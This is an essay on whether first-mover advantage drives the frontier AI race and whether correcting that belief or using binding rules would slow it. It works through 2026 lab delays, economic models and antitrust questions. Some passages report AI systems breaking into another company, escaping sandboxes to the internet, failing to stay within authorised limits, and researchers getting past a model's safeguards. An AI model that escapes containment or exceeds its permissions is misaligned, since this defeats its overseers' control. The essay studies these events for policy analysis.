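| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Prompt safety documentation | The release was experimental | Haste |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Its promise to pause | Pausing alone would not help, and the old rules were badly designed | Competition, money |

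None of these cases separates the effect of belief in a first-mover prize from other causes. Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on such a belief. If a lab loses $100 million for each week it is behind its rivals, as in an earlier invented example, a two-year pause would cost it about $10 billion even if being first were worth nothing. An accurate view of the prize would not persuade the lab to accept that loss.

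Refusing a short delay is more revealing than refusing a long one, because a lab loses few ordinary sales in two or three weeks. A lab that won't wait that long either expects some further benefit from being early or sees little point in the extra tests. The GPT-4o case is the closest example, but OpenAI's staff expected the model to pass, so its leaders may have thought they would learn nothing new from a second week of testing.

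Karnofsky's account also makes it harder to blame labs for overestimating the value of being first. He denies that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He declined to name them, so readers can't tell whether he meant Chinese or American companies. He also doesn't believe that a policy like Anthropic's will make any frontier lab slow down much on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work later in 2026, but they did so because of security incidents, not under such a pledge.

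In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) describes episodes such as Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's "Code Red" of December 2025 as the predictable result of a race with strong first-mover advantages. In the Code Red, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved resources away from planned products to respond to Google's Gemini. But Qi's paper, a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed, assumes that the advantage exists and doesn't test whether it caused either decision.

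Qi's model shows how much a small advantage from being first could matter. In it, two firms each choose when to release a product, which becomes better and safer the longer they develop it. Suppose each month of work closes about a fifth of the remaining gap to a perfect product, and the firms value money 2% less for each month they wait. By Qi's equations, a firm with no rival would release after 12 months. Two competing firms would release after about five months if the first to release kept 55% of the market, and after about three and a half if it kept 60%. Labs that behaved like this would give up most of their development time for a modest lasting advantage in market share, whether that advantage was real or imagined. Unlike the firms in the model, though, real labs also use extra months to make a model more capable, which can make it more dangerous.

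## What has it cost labs to wait?

A lab that holds back a finished model gives up whatever it would have gained by selling it sooner, so comparing its sales before and after a delay is a rough test of what being first is worth. The test works best when someone else forces the delay. Labs tend to choose delays when they would lose little money by waiting, for instance because their older models are selling well, so chosen delays probably make waiting look less costly than it usually is.

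The cost of waiting also depends on what the lab delays. A lab that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately, while a lab that pauses training loses none until the model would have gone on sale, which may be months later.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei worried that releasing it would start a race, so he kept it for internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the decision to wait probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In 2026 Amodei called the choice "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had "probably ceded the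 lead on consumer AI", according to NDTV.

Perrigo gives no calculation, but OpenAI's sales suggest an upper limit on Anthropic's loss. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its president, Greg Brockman, says business customers provide most of its revenue. Individuals therefore bring in less than $5 billion a quarter. If an earlier release would have won Anthropic all those customers, waiting now costs it up to $20 billion a year in sales, before subtracting the expense of serving about a billion people who pay nothing.

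The likely figure is much lower. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026), and a company that small might have run out of computing power long before its audience matched ChatGPT's. Amodei also says a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models were, so OpenAI might have released a competitor to an early Claude within weeks. But even a one-in-ten chance of taking ChatGPT's place would be worth up to $2 billion a year on average, so "billions" is a reasonable guess.

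Amodei has a reason to describe the sacrifice as large. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took it as proof that Anthropic put safety above money, and Anthropic's executives counted their reputation for safety among the things that would keep the company at the frontier. Anthropic may have regained from businesses some of what it lost with individuals, since businesses often mention security and safety when they change models.

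### OpenAI's delays in 2025

Labs also wait for ordinary commercial reasons. In April 2025 Sam Altman delayed GPT-5 by "several months", according to Inc. Russia, because OpenAI could make it much better than planned and needed to prepare its servers for the rush of users. OpenAI released two interim models, o3 and o4-mini, and stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index until November, so it kept its lead despite the delay. A company that thought a few weeks could settle the market would have found it hard to wait this long unless it was confident that o3 would hold off its rivals.

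That July, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, this time to run more safety tests before a release that it could not take back. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* reports that Moonshot had released its own open-weight model, Kimi K2, earlier the same day. OpenAI's model came out in August. The delay can't have cost much in direct sales, because anyone could download the model for free.

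### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find weaknesses in software and combine them into sophisticated attacks. It gave only selected organisations access, so that they could fix their own software first, and said that everyone else would have to wait for better safeguards. The public got a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, at least ten weeks after Fortune first reported that Mythos existed.

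During those weeks Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from more than $30 billion in April to more than $47 billion in May. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, adds that the run rate was $10 billion at the end of 2025 and that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February. Nobody audits run rates, but the May figure looks about right. Anthropic's share filing gives revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth*, 2026), and four such quarters would bring in about $46 billion.

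Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had sold Mythos to everyone, but the difference was probably small. It released two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while it held Mythos back, and businesses were already adopting its coding agent quickly. It was also short of computing power and struggled to serve its existing customers, particularly at busy times. A lab in that position could charge more for a better model but otherwise gains little from launching it, because every new request uses chips that an existing customer wants.

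Holding Mythos back may even have helped Anthropic. Nolan counts the model's limited debut among the sources of the company's momentum, and news of a model too dangerous to sell probably made some buyers curious about Anthropic's other models. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's businesses in April, while Mythos was still restricted.

### Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration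 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

This suspension is the best test among the 2026 cases because Anthropic chose neither its date nor its length. If Fable 5 would have brought in an extra $100 million a week, the made-up value of a lead used earlier, the suspension cost about $270 million. That is 2% of Anthropic's revenue in a quarter when its sales more than doubled, so the loss would be too small to detect in its accounts.

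A lasting loss of customers would have shown up in the next quarter. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, while OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50%, according to Bloomberg. If the suspension caused the whole slowdown, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been about $28.7 billion, based on its second-quarter growth rate, instead of $17 billion. That puts the upper limit on the loss at 41%.

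That figure is not credible, because few companies more than double their sales every quarter for long. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models had become worse in practice than its rivals'. He says many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He adds that Fable has problems with data retention and that summer may be a slow season. But a smaller loss from the suspension is quite possible. If it had cost Anthropic a tenth of its third-quarter revenue, growth without it would have been about 61% instead of 47%, still a marked slowdown.

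The circumstances also favored Anthropic. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few had rebuilt their work around it, and they could still use Opus 4.8. No rival replaced Fable 5 at the top of Epoch's index before early August, although Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* noted that a Chinese model had matched a leading American one on cybersecurity tests just as the ban ended.

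The suspension left Fable 5 slightly worse to use. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the method the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic says the classifier stops that method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

For a lab about to sell shares, investors' reactions may matter more than lost sales. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after it disclosed financial details. AI shares were falling around the world at the time, so the suspension of Fable 5 probably didn't cause most of that drop. But if it caused just 1%, it reduced Anthropic's value by about $5 billion, more than 18 times the estimated loss of sales.

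### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI delayed training as well as releases. In July 2026 its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in August it found signs that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. In response, it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but puts no number on them. In a later post, OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research".

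GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it the world's most intelligent model. OpenAI's revenue grew that quarter, but the growth is poor evidence that the pause cost it little. OpenAI had probably trained, before July, most of what it sold that quarter, and Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks. Bloomberg also credits price cuts and AI agents for the growth.

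The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, and resumed on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the 11 days, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI then made repairs, so the pause led to some safety improvements that it would have missed by moving faster.

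The two pauses total about 25 days, but OpenAI may have had less to lose than usual. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Anthropic had also held models back and that Google had fallen behind again, so no rival was well placed to exploit a pause. He added that a cynic might say labs wanted to control their spending before selling shares or had run out of computing power. If either is true, OpenAI gave up little by stopping.

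The new safeguards also use computing power every day, and this continued after the pauses ended. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Meta's Muse

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.1 Terra that month, a cheaper model for routine work such as processing invoices. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of AI agents, at a twentieth of the cost. Customers therefore waited no more than two months for a better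 Astra, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

OpenAI's sales stalled during those months. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If that means quarterly revenue of $12.5 billion against a target of about $15.6 billion, the gap is $3.1 billion, or roughly $240 million a week.

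Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to a visible cost of waiting, but it is hard to say how much of the gap the missing model caused. OpenAI had been cutting prices, which lowers revenue unless customers buy much more. It may also have set its targets assuming that the summer's unusually fast growth would continue. If it set them after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it had already allowed for the model's absence.

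Meta has provided even less evidence. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken of delaying a Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to a Fortune headline, he claimed that more than 10 million people used Muse, and that demand was so high he had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. But Muse is a family of models, so those people may not have used the delayed one, and a single total can't show how many customers Meta lost through the delay.

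### How large a loss could the sales figures hide?

| Case | Length | Who decided | What waited | Sales afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Roughly six to nine months | Anthropic | Release | Claude never caught ChatGPT with individuals |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Several months | OpenAI | Release | OpenAI kept the index lead until November |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | At least ten weeks | Anthropic | General release | Run rate rose by more than half |
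| Fable 5, 2026 | 18 days | US government | Sales | Growth slowed to 47% a quarter |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Training | Revenue rose nearly 50% in the quarter |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI | Training and internal use | Run rate flat for two months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Up to two months | OpenAI | Release | The same flat two months |

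A delay of a few weeks clearly does not cost a lab most of its business if it already has customers and other good models on sale. This counts against Schillace's view that a few weeks can decide the long-run winner. The Claude case fits his view better, because ChatGPT's first users had no similar chatbot to compare it with. Waiting may cost a lab far more when a market is new than when customers already pay two suppliers.

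But the sales figures don't rule out a substantial loss. Fable 5's suspension could have cost Anthropic a tenth of its third-quarter revenue without anyone noticing. Over a year, a loss at that rate would come to about $6.8 billion. In the earlier invented example, where each percentage point of the market was worth $1 billion a year, that would be a lasting loss of about seven points. Someone could therefore accept the evidence from every case here and still believe that a few weeks' lead brings a lasting share of about that size.

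This test is less useful for judging a decisive prize, because a lab's sales can rise while it falls behind in the race for much more capable AI. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives 25 days after two equally good rivals wins 32% of the time instead of 33%. On a $1 trillion prize, that difference is worth about $13.5 billion if the prize certainly exists, and $135 million if there is a 1% chance that it does. OpenAI's willingness to stop for 25 days suggests that its leaders did not expect a few weeks to decide the race. But they may equally have feared that another break-in would lead regulators to stop the work for much longer.

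OpenAI kept moving towards AI that improves AI despite the pauses. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. Without the pauses, OpenAI might have reached this point a few weeks sooner. Whether those weeks mattered depends on how close its rivals were.

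## Would correcting the belief slow the race?

A lab that stopped overrating the value of being first would slow down only if that belief was why it hurried. The race as a whole would slow only if enough labs and their investors accepted the correction and each lab expected its rivals to act on it too.

Better evidence about first movers won't remove the pressure on a lab that is hurrying to cover its computing bills. Sales figures would also have little effect on someone racing for a decisive prize, since even a 1% chance of winning it can be worth more than an ordinary lead.

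Investors matter because they can overrule a lab's leaders or take their money elsewhere. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs start level, each with a 33% chance of the prize. Suppose one lab's leaders come to think that an early arrival counts for half as much as they had believed. By Gan's formulas, the lab would cut the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to about 8%, and would arrive about 11 months after its rivals. The leaders would then put its chance of the prize at 25%, but an investor who held the old view would put it at 18% and might want to replace them.

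Many investors own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They are the most likely to accept the correction, since they don't need either lab to beat the other. But if they pressed both labs to slow down, they might appear to be organising an agreement between competitors.

The last condition concerns what each lab expects of the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, two firms can settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety, depending on the danger. In the earlier invented example, a firm at full speed raised its own profits by 20% a year and cut its rival's by 10%. The table shows what the firms could settle into if both learned that the 20% is really 15%.

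| Yearly danger of being ahead of safety | At 20% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing only | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | Pacing; endless racing is no longer stable |

At a danger of 6%, correcting the belief may not change anything. Each firm does best to race if the other races, even though both would prefer that they slow down together. A small loss from slowing alone can be enough to keep a firm racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival never slows keeps racing because slowing would earn it 1.5% less.

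### One lab or all of them

Gan calculated what happens when one lab restrains itself and its two rivals respond as they choose. The second row below is an estimate that falls between two of Gan's cases, and the other rows are Gan's results.

| Who slows down | Their research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 75% |
| One lab, which now thinks the contest half as decisive | About 8% | About 45% | About 67% |
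| All three labs, which now think so | 8% | – | 49% |
| One lab, which adopts the best common share | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| All three, under a rule that may delay arrival by up to 12 months | 7.7% | – | 47% |
| All three, under a rule without that limit | 0.06% | – | 6% |

If only one lab changes its mind, the effect is roughly 30% of what it would be if all the labs did. A lab that went all the way to 0.06% would achieve 27% of what a common rule would, but its chance of winning the prize would drop to about 1%, so few boards would approve the move.

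A shared correction, on the other hand, slows the race nearly as much as a binding rule with a 12-month limit. So if every lab halved its estimate of the advantage of being first, governments would gain little by adding a modest rule. But it would be difficult to get all three labs to lower their estimates, and to keep them low when a new result makes the advantage look large again.

A correction that shrank the expected prize could also make rivals less likely to slow down when one lab does. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows down a little, its rivals slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway. When the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

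### The missile gap

The United States once corrected a mistaken belief about an arms race during the race. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In August 1960, the US recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite. In June 1961, the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. That September, with much better satellite coverage, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Historians now put the true number at about four. The US already had more missiles than that and a much larger bomber force.

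The correction was about as good as one could expect. It was based on photographs, senior officials accepted it within months, and in October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public that the US was ahead. Yet the American buildup did not slow. The force grew from a few dozen long-range land-based missiles at the end of 1961 to 1,054 in 1967, though it might have grown even more without the photographs, since some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand.

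Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, explained in a 1967 speech that the photographs showed what the Soviet Union had, but he had to plan for what it might build. He said the US would not have needed so many missiles if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, now publicly known to be behind, built quickly and passed the American total around 1970.

The missile gap was a mistake about the size of a rival's lead, whereas labs may be misjudging the value of a lead. A closer parallel would be a lab that wrongly believes a competitor is about to release something much better. McNamara's explanation still applies to both kinds of mistake. A lab can't tell from past seven-week leads what its rivals will have next year, and a lab that plans for the worst will keep building.

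### How a correction could backfire

Labs could also take evidence that leads are short as a sign that customers are disloyal, which could make them race harder. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, three labs competed for $300 billion, and each could keep another $100 billion without winning. Suppose labs learn that customers leave so easily that each can count on keeping only $50 billion. The prize then makes up two-thirds of the industry's value instead of half. A lab would now accept a month's delay only if it removed a danger of at least about 10.8%, up from 8.3%, and that increase is enough to push research to its ceiling of 95%. To slow the race, a correction has to lower what labs expect to win by more than it lowers what they expect to keep.

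A smaller expected prize could also reduce spending on safety. A lab that expects to be worth $200 billion should pay up to $2 billion to remove a 1% chance of ruin, but only up to $1 billion if it expects to be worth half as much. Its investors would probably give it less money too, which could leave less for expensive monitoring. But less money would also mean fewer chips for building stronger models. Gan's model can't show which effect is larger, because it assumes computing power doubles every six months whatever investors think.

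Correcting the belief might also lead labs to pursue a decisive advantage. A lab that gives up on keeping customers could decide that only self-improving AI is worth its spending. It would then release fewer models and use more of them internally, where outsiders see less.

### Who could make the correction

Labs already know that leads are short, because they watch the same rankings as everyone else. Nobody outside a lab can see how much money a lead brings in or how much of that revenue lasts. Share prospectuses would be the natural place to publish this. A company could report its weekly sales before and after a rival matched its best model, how many large customers then cut their spending, and what its own delays had cost. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't separate customer loyalty from growth in this way.

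A lab would object that such figures help its competitors. Labs could also face legal trouble if they exchanged the figures directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists sharing competitively sensitive information among the antitrust problems that cooperation on safety can raise. Reporting the figures to investors avoids most of the legal trouble, and a rule that covered every listed lab would leave none of them at a disadvantage. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so for now the rule would miss one of the two largest labs.

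People may also resist the evidence, as they did in Bolton's experiments.

Officials could stop describing AI as a race that one country will win. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, and added that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Dropping this language would do no harm and might make it easier for a government to slow its own companies. But Bessent probably believes what he said, so he and his counterparts in Beijing would need persuading first.

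Doubts about racing are already common inside the labs. Two days before Bessent spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Curi and colleagues also report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Both men still work at labs that are building stronger models. Their doubts are more about the danger of AI than the value of being first, but they show how little changing one person's mind can achieve if that person can't make rivals stop.

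### Changing the reward instead

Some proposals would make being first less valuable, which would work even on labs that have estimated the prize correctly.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a promise to donate part of any enormous profits. They mainly wanted to spread the gains more fairly, but Bova and colleagues found that the clause could also make a race safer.

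In the earlier invented example, winning is worth $100 billion, coming second $50 billion and a disaster nothing. The leader can take only enough care for a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so it expects $40 billion. Suppose every lab promised two-thirds of its winnings to good causes and valued each donated dollar at 75 cents. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, the follower would no longer gain by cutting safety to overtake, so the leader could be completely safe. The leader would expect $83 billion, made up of the $33 billion it kept and donations it valued at $50 billion. The follower would expect $67 billion instead of $20 billion, so both would want to sign. The leader would refuse any such clause only if it valued a donated dollar at less than about 29 cents.

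The gains look large because the model makes the danger very sensitive to the gap between first and second place. They also depend on everyone signing. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no lab risks being the only one to give its profits away. A single refusal, perhaps from a lab in another country, would then keep it from taking effect. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that the labs would still prefer the clause to none after learning who was ahead, though the leader would want to weaken it. This reply covers the period before anyone has won, so it doesn't address what a winner might do afterwards.

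Labs could also publish their research. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab releases each finding about capabilities at once. No lab can then get ahead, so arriving first brings no advantage. Each lab's research also advances every other lab, so each takes into account the full danger of going faster. The labs in the model would slow to 0.06%, the same rate a common rule would set. Removing the contest while the labs kept their findings private would slow them only to 0.33%.

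Delayed publication would do much less. Publishing after four months would cap a lab's lead, but a lab could still get a month ahead of its rivals, and in the model that month would be worth exactly as much as before. Gan also notes that labs would keep some research private and that foreign rivals would read what they published.

### Binding everyone

A rule that bound every lab would apply whatever the labs believed about the value of being first. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why such promises are hard to turn into an agreement. In 2023 an open letter asked every lab to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands signed it, but no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would.

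Under American law, a contract with checks and penalties, the obvious remedy, could be worse than no contract. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and selling products. The features that would make it work, such as commitments, notices and inspections, would also give a prosecutor the evidence needed to challenge it.

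Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence. The US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more charitably, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A lab that relied on this defence would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

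A looser arrangement might be easier to defend. Each lab could contract separately with the same auditor, which would test that lab's models and tell it when to pause. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Felstead sees a law as the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon.

### The proposals of 2026

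Protesters have asked for something close to Anthropic's offer. In July 2026, marchers in San Francisco demanded that every major lab's chief executive promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A lab gives up little by making a conditional promise, because the promise binds nobody until everyone has made it. The windfall clause would work the same way. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that month urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. In September, Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

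Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he proposed outside evaluators working inside labs, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis as a supporter. None of them promised to slow down alone.

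Evaluators inside a lab could help a slowdown last. Fudenberg and Koh study a case where a firm's new models stay hidden until it releases them. A firm that secretly breaks an agreement can build up a lead before its rival notices, and it gains more the longer that takes. An evaluator who reports on internal models lets the rival notice sooner.

How much secrecy matters depends on the danger. This example uses the same invented profits, before the correction from 20% to 15%, and assumes that firms discount future profits by 15% a year. If being ahead of safety carries a 5.2% yearly danger of disaster, the firms can sustain a slowdown only when models stay hidden for less than about five months. At 6%, they could tolerate about two years, and above 10%, a delay of any length. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for at least ten weeks, though it announced the model during that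 time. On these numbers, secrecy would break an agreement to slow down only if the danger were barely large enough to justify one. The calculation may understate the problem because it assumes that a hidden AI model can't cause harm or speed up its owner's research.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in the model.

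The audits could still make the race less dangerous. In Gan's calculation, the chance of catastrophe was 54% with a 25% safety share, which labs partly offset by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, it would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would offset between a quarter and a third of the improvement by speeding up.

Gan's model leaves out two ways the accord might slow labs anyway. An auditor who finds a problem can delay a release if the lab acts on the finding. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, and labs that know more about one another may become more willing to believe that a rival will hold back. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, which weakens both effects.

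So far, no public evidence shows that the labs have slowed down together. In its October assessment, METR found that Anthropic was speeding up, and OpenAI released another flagship model in November.

### Would slowing down protect the biggest labs?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026) that the labs want a truce for commercial reasons. Customers can switch chatbots easily, so a lab that spends billions on a new model must start again as soon as a rival releases a better one. In his view, the labs could escape this cycle only by agreeing to stop competing, which would be illegal and would leave the market to Chinese open-weight models. He suspects that alarm about superintelligence could help the companies win government permission for such a pact.

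Doctorow starts from the view that being first brings no lasting reward, which is the view a correction would spread. If he is right, labs that accept it will be as eager to stop spending as to be safe, and a joint slowdown would serve both aims. An outsider could not easily tell which aim had motivated them.

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raises the opposite objection. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he defends open models as good for security, innovation and competition, and discusses what happens if a handful of labs dominate. His firm told US antitrust agencies in April that legal protection for collaborations should depend partly on market power and industry concentration (a16z, *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment*, 2026). A pause agreed by the few leading labs would probably fail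 that test. The firm invests in start-ups that compete with the large labs, and also in OpenAI.

Other critics focus on Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. It says he wants the federal government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests and to restrict open-source models. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, calls this strategy "regulatory capture". Amodei replied on X that concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation or distributing it widely is a false choice. He added that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

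A better reply is that the effect depends on what the rule limits. Requiring costly tests of every developer would favour companies that can afford them. Limiting how fast the most advanced models improve would slow the leaders and let everyone else catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm ahead waits while the one behind goes at full speed until it catches up. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if only the leaders paused for a year, they would lose more than their current lead. Incumbents trying to protect themselves would be unlikely to choose such a rule unless it came with restrictions on open models.

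The critics' case is therefore strongest on those restrictions. They would protect the leaders' sales, but a slowdown might not hold without them, because an open-weight model that nobody can recall could overtake the labs that had paused. A rule could avoid most of this conflict by setting the same limit for every developer, at the level where the leaders had paused, and leaving smaller developers alone until they reached it.

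Gan's model gives some reason to treat a research limit differently from a price agreement. Under a common limit, labs move computing power from research to customers, who get more service from existing AI models but wait longer for better ones. But Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show that customers would gain overall. Labs that no longer had to outspend one another on research might also have less reason to cut prices, and an antitrust agency would have to watch for that.
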